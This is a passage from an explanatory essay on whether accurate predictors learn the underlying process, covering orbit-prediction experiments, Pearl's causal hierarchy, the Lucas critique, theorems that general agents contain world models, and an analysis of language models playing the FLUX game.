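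In the same experiments, more accurate predictors did not always follow physical laws more closely. Angular momentum, which depends on a planet's mass, distance and sideways speed, stays constant in a real orbit. When Christou and colleagues added a component to one predictor that calculates how bodies move relative to each other, its squared error in position fell from 0.20 to 0.06, but the angular momentum of its simulated planets drifted more than before.

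### Is force the right thing to look for?

Vafa and colleagues describe their simulated planets as obeying Newton's laws, but according to their appendix, they generated each trajectory by solving Kepler's equation. They also left out the planets' pull on one another. The program therefore computed ellipses and didn't need to calculate forces. If the generative process means the steps that produced the observations, a network that fits ellipses has come closer to it than one that calculates forces. Newton's law is still the better theory of real planets because it accounts for how they pull one another slightly off elliptical paths.

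Force also depends on the planet's mass, which the positions hardly reveal if the planet is tiny compared with its star. The simulated planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000. The lightest and the heaviest would follow practically the same path around the same star, although the force on the heaviest would be 10,000 times as strong. The orbit does reveal the star's mass, since a star with four times the mass makes a planet at the same distance go round in half the time. It also reveals the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

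Vafa and colleagues took several steps to reduce this problem. For the solar system, they scaled the forces on each orbit, which removes the planet's mass. In the larger experiment, they provided two force measurements from every test system, enough for a learner to work out the effect of both masses. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move visibly and both masses can be inferred from their positions. That network did no better, and the formula fitted to its force predictions was m₁/exp(r). The missing masses therefore do not explain the failure, though they did give an advantage to the oracle, which received the masses directly.

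Looking at many orbits together gives more information about the law than any one of them. If a star's pull weakens as 1/rⁿ, then the number of circular orbits a planet completes per year falls with the size of the orbit as

frequency ∝ a^(−(n + 1)/2)

Under the inverse-square law of gravity, a planet's orbital frequency is proportional to the size of its orbit raised to the power −1.5, which is Kepler's third law. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a network that learned to predict its own representation of simulated planets from their positions and velocities, without physical labels. When the researchers compared frequencies in this representation with the sizes of the orbits, they found an exponent of −1.4991, which corresponds to a force that weakens with distance to the power 1.998. The network had captured a regularity from which a physicist could derive the inverse-square law. However,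 the researchers already knew which two quantities to compare, and the result does not show that the network could derive the law itself.

Networks can also recover the law of gravity if their designers supply the rest of the theory. In 2023 work cited by Vafa and colleagues, Pablo Lemos and others built Newton's laws of motion into a network, trained it on orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Because the laws of motion already relate force to acceleration, the network only had to learn how the gravitational force depends on mass and distance.

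## What does knowing the process allow that prediction does not?

A network that predicts orbits accurately may still fail to infer the force on a planet. Knowing the process helps answer questions that can't be answered from the distribution of observations alone. These include questions about the effects of interventions, and counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A forecaster also has to know which past regularities will still hold when conditions change.

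### Two variables that agree 80% of the time

Suppose two variables, X and Y, are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they agree 80% of the time. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) then have probability 0.4 each, and the other two have probability 0.1 each. If we observe X = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

At least two processes fit these numbers. X might be a coin toss that causes Y, with Y matching X 80% of the time. Or Y might be the coin toss and cause X, as a disease causes a symptom, with X matching Y 80% of the time. If X causes Y, setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, setting X has no effect on Y, just as painting spots on people does not give them measles, so the probability stays at 0.5.

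The two processes also lead to different predictions after a change. Suppose the cause, whether X or Y, equals 1 more often than before, and X now equals 1 in 74% of cases. If X causes Y, the old forecasts of Y from X still hold. If Y causes X, then Y must now equal 1 in 90% of cases, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The probability that Y = 1 when X = 0 is then 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69.

| Chance that Y is 1 | If X causes Y | If Y causes X |
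|---|---|---|
| after seeing X = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| after setting X to 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| after seeing X = 0, before the change | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| after seeing X = 0, once the cause is more common | 0.2 | 0.69 |

Counterfactual questions can remain open even after experiments have shown that X causes Y. In one version of the process, Y takes X's value unless an independent random event flips it, which happens 20% of the time. In another, Y copies X 60% of the time and is otherwise a fair coin toss, which also makes them agree 80% of the time. Every experiment on X gives the same results in both versions. But if X and Y were both 1 in a particular case, the versions differ on whether Y would still have been 1 had X been 0. In the version with flips, Y would have been 0, because no flip occurred. In the version with copying, there is a 25% chance that Y's value came from the coin toss and would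 have been 1 anyway. Nobody can rerun the same case with a different X to find out which version is right.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions into three levels, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define them as follows:

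| Level | Typical question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X = x tell us about Y? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention | What will Y be if someone sets X to x? | P(y given do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | X was x′ and Y was y′. What would Y have been if X had been x? | P(yₓ given x′, y′) |

The definitions start from a structural causal model. It has background variables with a probability distribution, and an equation for every other variable that calculates its value from its causes. An intervention on X replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. To answer a counterfactual question, one first updates the probabilities of the background variables based on what actually happened, then replaces the equation and recalculates.

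In the main example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension occurs in 95% of these patients and in nobody else. Doctors prescribe a drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

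In the observed data, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. The drug looks good only because most of the people who receive it are resistant. If doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. At the counterfactual level, we can also see that the doctors chose well. The drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died, and it would have killed about 89% of the untreated patients who survived.

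The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues is that, for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, since one can always construct another model with the same observations but different effects of interventions. There are some between doing and imagining. For example, if Y copies X exactly, experiments also determine the counterfactuals. When the lower level does not determine an answer, more data from that level or more computing power would not supply it.

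Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible, because people often know part of the process. Suppose an observer of the drug example knows that doctors take only hypertension into account, but has never heard of resistance. The observer can separate the treated patients by whether they have hypertension. All of the treated patients with hypertension survive, and 1.6% of those without it do. Weighting these figures by the share of all patients in each group gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or about 25%, which is the correct survival rate if everyone is treated. So predicting the effect of an intervention may require knowing something about how people chose the treatment, but not the whole mechanism of the disease.

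### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Economists encountered the difference between seeing and doing when they used forecasting equations to choose policies. In 1958, A. W. Phillips published a curve showing that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reports that Phillips fitted the curve to data from 1861 to 1913, found that data from the following decades lay close to it, and called his conclusions tentative. Economists later built similar equations into large forecasting models, whose simulations implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

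Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such simulations were worthless as a guide to policy, however well the models forecast. He illustrated this with a model of suppliers who see the price in their own market but not the general price level. A higher price may mean that their product has become more valuable relative to others, in which case they should produce more. It may also mean that all prices have risen, in which case they should not. The general price level is a latent state for these suppliers, who estimate it from their own price and past experience. Adding up their decisions gives

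output above trend = θβ · (inflation − expected inflation), with θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here β is how strongly suppliers respond to relative prices, τ² is the variance of relative prices across markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value.

Suppose θ is 1/2, β is 1 and people expect inflation of 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who plots many such years will find a stable line. If policy then raises inflation to 4% every year, output returns to trend once people expect 4%, because inflation no longer surprises them on average. Extrapolating from the line would wrongly predict that output stays 1% above trend. The slope can also change if the new policy makes prices less predictable. If σ² triples, θ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, because suppliers now attribute more of any price rise to general inflation.

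The old line describes how output and inflation moved together while one policy was in force. Since people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models." He did not dispute that the models forecast well. Forecasters regularly adjusted their equations after recent errors, which kept forecasts for the next few quarters roughly right but gave no information about the long-run effects of a new policy.

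Lucas also estimated how large the mistakes could be. Economists had predicted the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms would expect any credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to invest while it lasts. For a credit that starts about once every five years and lasts one year, Lucas calculated that the effect could be 4.5 times as large as the standard method implied.

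Lucas acknowledged that others had anticipated him, including the economist Jacob Marschak. Trygve Haavelmo had made the general point in 1944 with the example of a car. On a flat, dry road, one can measure a very accurate relation between throttle pressure and the car's top speed. This relation does not show how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as some part of the car changes. Haavelmo called relations "autonomous" to the extent that they still hold after such changes. Bareinboim and colleagues also credit Haavelmo and Marschak with the idea of representing an intervention by changing an equation.

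### How much does the critique matter in practice?

The 1970s seemed to confirm the critique, because inflation and unemployment rose together. Lucas pointed out that the forecasting equations had roughly predicted the start of the inflation but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed. Keynesian economists generally attributed the shift to other causes, and one episode is not enough to separate the effect of changed expectations from the effects of everything else that happened that decade.

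Direct evidence for the Lucas critique has been hard to find. *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (Ericsson and Irons, 1995) reviewed the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Ericsson, Irons and others also tested whether the coefficients of particular equations stayed the same when policy changed, and often found that they did. But Jesper Lindé showed in 2001 that such tests can miss changes in the coefficients when samples are as small as those economists usually have.

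Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offered an explanation for the apparent stability. He simulated an economy in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its rule for setting interest rates by about as much as the US central bank seems to have done. He then fitted equations that use only past values, and their coefficients barely changed when the policy did. A simpler version of his model shows why. If people give moderate weight to their forecasts, a switch by the central bank from a weak to a strong response lowers the effect of last period's output on this period's from about 0.92 to 0.88. If they rely on forecasts very heavily, the effect falls from 0.65 to 0.37. The critique applies in both cases, but the smaller shift would be hard to notice in real data.

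A model built from people's supposed motives will not necessarily do better, because its latent states and rules can be wrong. Vansteenberghe cites a study by Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer, who found that some models with explicit expectations were less stable across policy changes than equations based on past values.

The apparent disappearance of the Phillips curve is some of the strongest evidence that policy affects it. Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argue that when a central bank stabilises inflation, the data will show little relation between inflation and unemployment, even if the underlying relation is unchanged. The thermostat that halves any difference in temperature every hour hides the heater's effect for a similar reason.

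Economists can also answer some policy questions without a full model. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that the old equations remain useful for changes so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them. For a broad family of linear models, McKay and Wolf (2023) prove in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* that a researcher can predict the effects of a new policy rule from the effects of shocks to the existing one, provided that the shocks include news about future policy as well as immediate surprises. Records of enough different interventions can therefore replace a detailed account of what people want and how they decide.

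The same problem arises for neural networks that simulate an economy. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) compares models that learn only how an economy behaves under one policy with models that separate the policy rule from people's preferences and the available technology, so that one can replace the rule and keep the rest. The networks that did not separate them did worse when the policy changed, as Lucas's argument implies.

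### An agent that can adapt to every change

Lucas showed that a good forecaster may not know how to act when the rules change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) examine whether an agent that always acts well after a change must know the causes at work. They define a causal world model as a network of causes and effects, with the probability of each effect given its causes.

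Their agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing some of the variables in its environment, and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- **The decision does not affect the environment.** Forecasting and diagnosis qualify, but driving a car does not.
- **The best decision depends on the environment.** Otherwise the agent could ignore every change.
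- **The agent copes with a very large set of changes.** These include setting any variable to a fixed value, shifting or swapping its values, and choosing among such interventions at random. They cover variables that the agent cannot observe.
- **The agent knows which change has occurred.** This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge the task still requires would also be necessary without this help.

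Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all such environments, someone who knew the agent's best decision after every change could reconstruct the causal network of the variables that influence the reward, along with all their probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the reward but not its average.

The two-variable example shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing Y correctly, without seeing either variable. We tell it that someone will set X to 1 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to 0. The chance that Y is 1 is then

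q · P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1))

The agent should guess 1 as soon as this chance exceeds 0.5. If X causes Y, that happens when q passes 0.625, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If Y causes X, the chance is at most 0.5, so the agent should never switch to 1. We can therefore work out the effect of X on Y by watching when the agent changes its guess, without asking it about causes or looking inside it.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose average reward is slightly below the best possible. One can still reconstruct an approximate causal model, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall, although the model may miss weak causal links. They also prove the reverse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find nearly optimal decisions after any of these changes. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients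 have already received an unfamiliar treatment. To judge the patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem is strong evidence that knowledge of causes and the ability to adapt go together, but its conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its decisions contain the same information as one. An enormous table listing the best decision after every possible change would qualify, even if no part of it represented a cause. No one has shown that existing systems are robust to such a large set of changes, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal less of the causal network. The theorem also does not cover the central banks that Lucas wrote about, because their decisions affect the economy,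 although a later theorem deals with agents that act on their environment.

The result does not show how an agent could acquire the causal model. If the training data fit more than one causal model, no method can guarantee good decisions after every change. For example, a learner that has seen only pairs of X and Y cannot know whether to predict 0.2 or 0.69 in the last row of the table above. Unlabelled data from the new conditions could help. If the learner knows that someone has made Y more common, and X becomes more common too, then Y must influence X.

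### What can a predictor learn from text and logs?

The text that language models train on describes interventions and their results, because people write about what they do. It contains reports of clinical trials, changes to computer programs followed by test results, and complaints about what happened after someone followed a recipe. Language models therefore have more to learn from than a learner that has only seen pairs of X and Y. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that they struggle with counterfactual questions because their training data record what happened and not what would have happened otherwise. This is true of counterfactuals, since nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, but the argument does not apply to interventions.

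Suppose a log of X and Y also marks the entries in which an experimenter set X by tossing a coin. A network trained to predict Y will learn separate probabilities for marked and unmarked entries. Among the marked entries with X = 1, Y is 1 in 80% of cases if X causes Y, and in 50% if Y causes X. The network has then learned the effect of an intervention by ordinary prediction. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the log contains the results of interventions, even though the network performs none.

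It matters that the entries from experiments are marked. Suppose Y causes X and half the entries come from experiments, but none are marked. Y is then 1 in 65% of the entries with X = 1, which is wrong both as a forecast for an ordinary case and as the effect of an intervention. A record of an action can mislead in the same way if it leaves out people's reasons for acting. The doctors in the drug example intervene all the time, but their case notes would make the drug look effective to anyone who ignored hypertension.

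Even clean experiments may not cover the intervention we want to predict. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, argues that a model of a physical system will generalise beyond the conditions used to calibrate it only if its form allows it to discover the mechanism, which usually means a short equation. One of the paper's examples is a chemical system with a reaction term proportional to u(1 − u²), where u describes the state of the material. When u is 0.1, u(1 − u²) is 0.099, so a learner that had seen only weak inputs could fit the simpler rule u almost perfectly. When u is 0.9, the true value is 0.171 and the simpler rule is more than five times too high. To avoid this error, the learner would have needed stronger inputs or prior knowledge of the chemistry. A preference for short equations would not have helped, because the wrong equation is the shorter one.

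How well language models reason about causes depends partly on what their training text covers. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that they had achieved the best scores on some tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about whether this was genuine causal reasoning. A model may answer that smoking causes cancer because it has read that sentence many times.

Newer tests are designed to make memory less useful. *METER* (2026) contains 4,145 short texts, each with questions about causes, interventions and counterfactuals. In one example, a model has to infer that a procedure to clear a blocked artery will restore blood flow. Using the same text for all three kinds of question makes it easier to see which kind is hard for a model. But the texts supply the causal relations, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can apply relations it has read, not that it can discover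 them from data.

A test could give a model the frequencies of X and Y and ask what setting X to 1 would do. The model should answer that the frequencies do not settle it. If it confidently said 0.8, it would have confused observing that X is 1 with setting X to 1. *ACED-Bench* (2026) evaluates language-model agents on how they gather causal evidence and act on it. An agent that was allowed to set X could answer the question by experiment. In twenty trials with X set to 1, it should expect Y to be 1 about 16 times if X causes Y and about 10 times if it does not. If the agent concluded that X causes Y whenever Y was 1 at least 14 times, it would be right more than 90% of the time in either case.

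## Does acting well require a model of the process?

Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover agents whose decisions affect their environment, such as a robot crossing a room. The robot's movements change what it will observe next, but it can look again after every step. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that looking again makes an internal model largely unnecessary. More recent theorems show that some kinds of competence do require an agent to know how its actions change the environment.

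### Using the world instead of a model

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Brooks built them from simple units that ran in parallel and connected perception directly to action. He included no central description of the office for the units to share, because he thought it was better for the robots to sense the world directly than to rely on a model of it.

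In a critical reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) explains the approach with an imaginary insect that eats sugar and has slow predators. One unit makes it feed when it senses sugar, another makes it run when a predator comes close, and a third stops it just before a collision. The wiring determines which unit overrides which. No part of the insect predicts what its actions will do, even though it appears to choose between goals.

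This design works if the surroundings contain enough cues. A robot that has to find doors may only need to detect a top right corner and a bottom left corner, suitably placed, which takes much less computation than reconstructing the room. The cue works as long as the robot stays upright and the type of door doesn't change. Like the six-row table for the 0-1-random source, it describes a regularity that holds under certain conditions but doesn't include the rules that explain it.

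Kirsh accepts that this approach can work for many tasks. A person can solve a jigsaw puzzle mostly by looking, because a correctly placed piece never has to be moved later. Tasks are harder when present perception does not provide all the relevant information. When someone makes tea for guests, the number of cups depends on how many people are in the next room, and the tray must be loaded so that it can be carried there safely. Kirsh's other examples are predicting what other people will do, taking precautions against distant dangers, and following advice given from another person's point of view.

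Kirsh concludes that such tasks require concepts, meaning the ability to recognise a property in different things and consider it in situations that have not occurred. Concepts are a weaker requirement than an accurate model of how the environment changes, since people often manage by remembering a similar case. Part of the dispute is also about what counts as a representation. Kirsh notes that Brooks's robots had representations in a loose sense, because their signals varied with edges and other features of the surroundings. Brooks was objecting to symbols that a system can combine and reason with.

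### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its actions change the environment. The "world model" it has learned is an approximation to P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that these probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other.

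A goal in their theorem is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a particular state and then taking a particular action. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. It must stay within this margin for every goal up to depth n.

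The proof uses either-or goals that work like a choice between two bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability P, and we want to find P by watching a robot that knows the workshop. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

- Press the green button, then pull the lever 50 times, with the hatch opening at most k times.
- Press the red button, then pull the lever 50 times, with the hatch opening more than k times.

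The robot cannot influence how often the hatch opens, so its chance of success depends on which button it presses. If P is 0.5, it should press red when k is 5 and green when k is 45. We repeat the question for every k and note where the robot switches. The probability of at most 24 openings is 44%, and the probability of at most 25 is 56%, so a perfect agent switches to green when k reaches 25. Dividing 25 by the 50 attempts gives 0.5, the correct value of P.

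An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only by so much, because the alternative it picks must be at least 1 − δ times as likely to succeed as the other. Richens and colleagues show that the switch must come within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average number of openings. With 50 attempts and P = 0.5, the standard deviation is 3.54. If δ is 0.1, the switch can be at most 3.73 openings from the average, so the estimate of P is off by at most 3.73/50, or about 0.075.

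Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for going to the lever and pulling it and one for the result. With the button press, 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. In terms of depth, the general bound is

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/90), or 0.075 again. The bound is loose here. When k is 24, the green alternative is only 80% as likely to succeed as the red one, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 cannot choose it. The agent has to switch at exactly 25, and someone who saw it switch there could conclude that P was between about 0.485 and 0.515.

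Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition rule. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 has the same error bound of 0.075 if its goals have a depth of 901. The bound is less informative for rare outcomes. If P is 0.01, the bound for δ = 0.1 and depth 101 is about 0.015, larger than P itself, so the agent might treat the outcome as impossible.

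The theorem applies to agents trained only by reward, because it does not require the agent to have been designed around a model. But Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. As with Richens and Everitt's theorem, an enormous table of best actions would contain the same information.

The proof also uses unusual goals. An instruction to make a hatch open at most 25 times in 50 attempts is close to a direct question about probability, and a robot could cook and clean well without being able to follow such instructions. The proof needs only about n of these goals for each probability, and Richens and colleagues think many other sets of simple tasks would also work. The more ordinary those tasks are, the more we can learn from the theorem about useful agents.

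Their experiment tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The researchers then estimated the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, using goals of depth up to 50. The average error was 0.157 for agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the method is more robust than the proof guarantees. However, the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment could not show whether an agent built without such a model would acquire the same knowledge.

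### What agents with simpler goals can leave out

According to Richens and colleagues' second theorem, an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may be perfect at every goal that it must achieve with its first action, yet we cannot use its choices to bound any individual transition probability. For example, if one lever opens the hatch more often than another, the agent should pull that lever whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. It has to know which lever is better, but not how good either one is. The proof uses a case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

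Looking further ahead does not by itself force an agent to learn the whole transition rule. A LessWrong post on how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment considers agents that maximise a single reward over time. The reward can be any function of the state that is not the same everywhere. In almost every environment, exactly one action is best in each state. Someone who at first considers all environments equally likely therefore learns, from the agent's complete list of choices,

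(number of states) × log₂(number of actions) bits

Recording which of five actions an agent takes in each of 20 states requires about 46 bits. The environment's transition rule can have 1,900 free probabilities, so the agent's choices provide about one bit for every 41 of them. If a mouse always opens the yellow box rather than the blue one, its choices show where the cheese is but little else about its surroundings.

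These results are consistent with Brooks's robots. Their designers fixed the goals in advance, and many of the robots' responses, such as stopping before a collision, had immediate purposes. The theorem applies to an agent that can carry out any of a large set of new instructions well without practice.

*Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, is sometimes cited for a much broader conclusion. Richens and colleagues point out that its proof only shows, under strong assumptions, that the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that takes the same action in every state would meet this condition, even though it contains no useful information about the system.

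An agent that can achieve every goal in an unchanging environment may still not know all the causal relationships in it. If two variables change together at each step, the agent can plan perfectly from the joint probability of their next values, without knowing which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

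### When the agent cannot see the state

The agent in the original theorem sees the current state, so the theorem concerns the rules by which states change and does not show that an agent must infer states it cannot observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose their actions partly at random.

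Randomness lets an agent get by with less knowledge. If the robot tosses a coin to decide between the buttons, it will succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, whatever P is. An agent with a failure rate of one half may therefore reveal nothing. For lower failure rates, an observer can look at which button the agent is more likely to press. Cifuentes proves that after N attempts the error is at most

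√( 2P(1 − P) · L / N ) + 2L / (3N) + 1/N, with L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the lever, with 50 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, L is 0.81 and the bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that does not randomise.

The same bound holds if the agent sees only part of the state, and even if all states look identical, so that it can never tell where it is. This is because the goals in the proof have no time limit. A robot that moves at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it as many times as the goal requires. It may achieve the goal without realising it, but its only important decision is which button to press at the start, and for that it needs to know P.

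The robot in this example knows part of the mechanism but does not track the state at all, so the extension does not show that acting well requires inferring hidden states. The result also depends on defining success by the true states, so the goal is met if the hatch opened enough times, whether or not the robot could see it. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, and all states look the same, a perfect agent needs to know nothing about the transition probabilities. He also suggests that the result might fail if the agent lost something by taking longer.

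Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot succeeds if it either presses green and then opens the hatch with a single pull, or presses red and then pulls the lever m times without the hatch opening. If P is 0.2, green has a 20% chance of success, while red has a 21% chance with seven pulls and 17% with eight. A perfect agent will switch from red to green when m reaches eight, which shows that P is between about 0.188 and 0.203. With eight pulls, the original either-or goals would only place P between 0.083 and 0.201. As the goal depth n increases, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n with these simpler goals, apart from a logarithmic factor, and 1/√n in the original theorem.

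*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to the question of hidden states. It studies agents that bet on what will follow particular actions and measures their regret, or how far their average results fall short of the best possible. If an agent's regret is low, its memory must distinguish between pasts that call for clearly different bets.

The 0-1-random source shows why. The pasts "10" and "01" give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for the bit after it. An agent that remembered only the next-bit forecast would have to place the same bet on the later bit in both cases. Always betting on 1 would lose every time after "01", and always betting on 0 would lose three quarters of the time after "10". To bet well in both cases, the agent must remember something that distinguishes the two pasts.

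This result is about what an agent must remember, so it bears more directly on state tracking. But the agent can meet the requirement by storing predictions, as in Littman and colleagues' method, without representing the hidden states. The tasks are also predictions with payoffs, so it is less surprising that doing well at them requires predictive memory. Other tasks require this memory only to the extent that success depends on similar distinctions.

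### A game that displays its whole state

Alaswad and colleagues think systems should infer hidden states and plan with them. They tested this view on a game they invented called FLUX, which starts with the row 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. Two players take turns to choose a number and either double it or halve it, rounding down. A number that reaches zero disappears from the row.

The first player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number is left. The other, the Amplifier, wins if the numbers add up to more than 20. If neither has happened by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain; otherwise, the Amplifier wins.

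A language model translated the written rules into a simulator. The researchers trained an agent in this simulator for 30,000 games, against random opponents and against itself. They used Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for each move in each position and adjusts it according to what happens next. The trained agent then played 100 games in each role against each of the language models GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent won 79% of the games and the language models won 11%. Alaswad and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to invalid moves, such as choosing a number that had already disappeared.

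They describe the result as an illustration and warn against drawing general conclusions about language models from it. Even so, they interpret it as evidence that language models struggle because they do not maintain an explicit state. They report that the models kept doubling large numbers when the total was already close to 20 and played worse as games went on.

However, nothing in the game was hidden. The researchers showed the language models the current row before every move, so they did not have to infer or remember it. Checking the total meant adding at most five numbers. The models may have confused the current row with older ones still in the conversation, which would be a failure to keep track of the state. But they may also have made arithmetic mistakes or chosen their moves carelessly.

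The invalid moves are hard to interpret for another reason. Alaswad and colleagues write that they replaced each invalid move with a random legal one, which implies that the game continued. But in their results, wins, losses and invalid moves add up to 100%, which suggests that an invalid move ended the game. They also counted answers in the wrong format as invalid. A list of the legal moves would probably have prevented many of these errors without improving the models' understanding of the game.

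The researchers also tested the trained agent against a player that moved at random and against a simple heuristic that looked only one move ahead. Comparing these results with those of the language models suggests a different explanation for the gap:

| Opponent of the trained agent | Wins as Shrinker | Wins as Amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| One-step heuristic | 0% | 100% |
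| GPT-4o | 8% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 16% |

As Amplifier, the heuristic beat the trained agent in all 1,000 games. It did no long-range planning and only preferred moves that increased the total and kept the row long, so a lack of such planning cannot explain why the language models did little better than random play in this role. The heuristic's wins also count against the conclusion of Alaswad and colleagues that looking further ahead was decisive, which they draw from the trained Amplifier winning every game against the heuristic Shrinker.

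The language models did better as Shrinker. They lost most of their 300 games against the trained Amplifier but won 28. That was better than random play, which won only about one game in 80, and the heuristic, which won none.

The trained agent's advantage may have come largely from practice. It had played 30,000 games, whereas the language models had only the written rules and the game in progress. The agent is also an odd example of planning with a world model. The simulator contained the transition rule, but Q-learning produces a table of moves and their values. The agent plays by looking up the current position and choosing the move with the highest value. Like Brooks's robots, it responds to what is in front of it without predicting what comes next.

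The simulator still helped by letting the agent practise under the correct rules with little compute. Since a language model wrote the simulator, a fairer comparison would let the language models use it too, either to practise or to try out moves before choosing one. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A small change would turn FLUX into a test of state tracking. The researchers could show the row once and then report only the moves, so that a player had to work out the current numbers. If a language model played much worse this way than with the row visible, the difference would measure how much having to track the state hurts its play.

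## Does training on hidden states instead of raw observations solve the problem?

Training a network to predict the source's state would give it a direct reason to track that state, which predicting observations may not do. Several methods seem to work this way, but they have no true states to train on, because their data contain only observations, sometimes with actions and rewards. Instead, they train the network to predict its own representation of a later observation. Papers on these methods often call that representation a "latent state", although it belongs to the network and not to the source.

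### Predicting a representation of the next image

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), the motivation is that a network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on texture, lighting and other details that may not matter for reasoning or action. For example, a driver needs to know where the next car will be but doesn't need to know how each leaf on the roadside trees will move.

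In a JEPA, an encoder turns the current observation into a representation, zₜ. A predictor then uses zₜ, and often an action aₜ, to estimate the representation of the next observation. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the representation that the encoder later produces:

L_pred = ‖ predictor(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁ ‖²

The encoder can reduce this loss to zero by giving every image the same representation, since the predictor is then always right. This is known as collapse. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes two standard remedies, penalising representations that vary too little and computing the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. *LeJEPA* (2025) instead pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, which a constant representation can't have.

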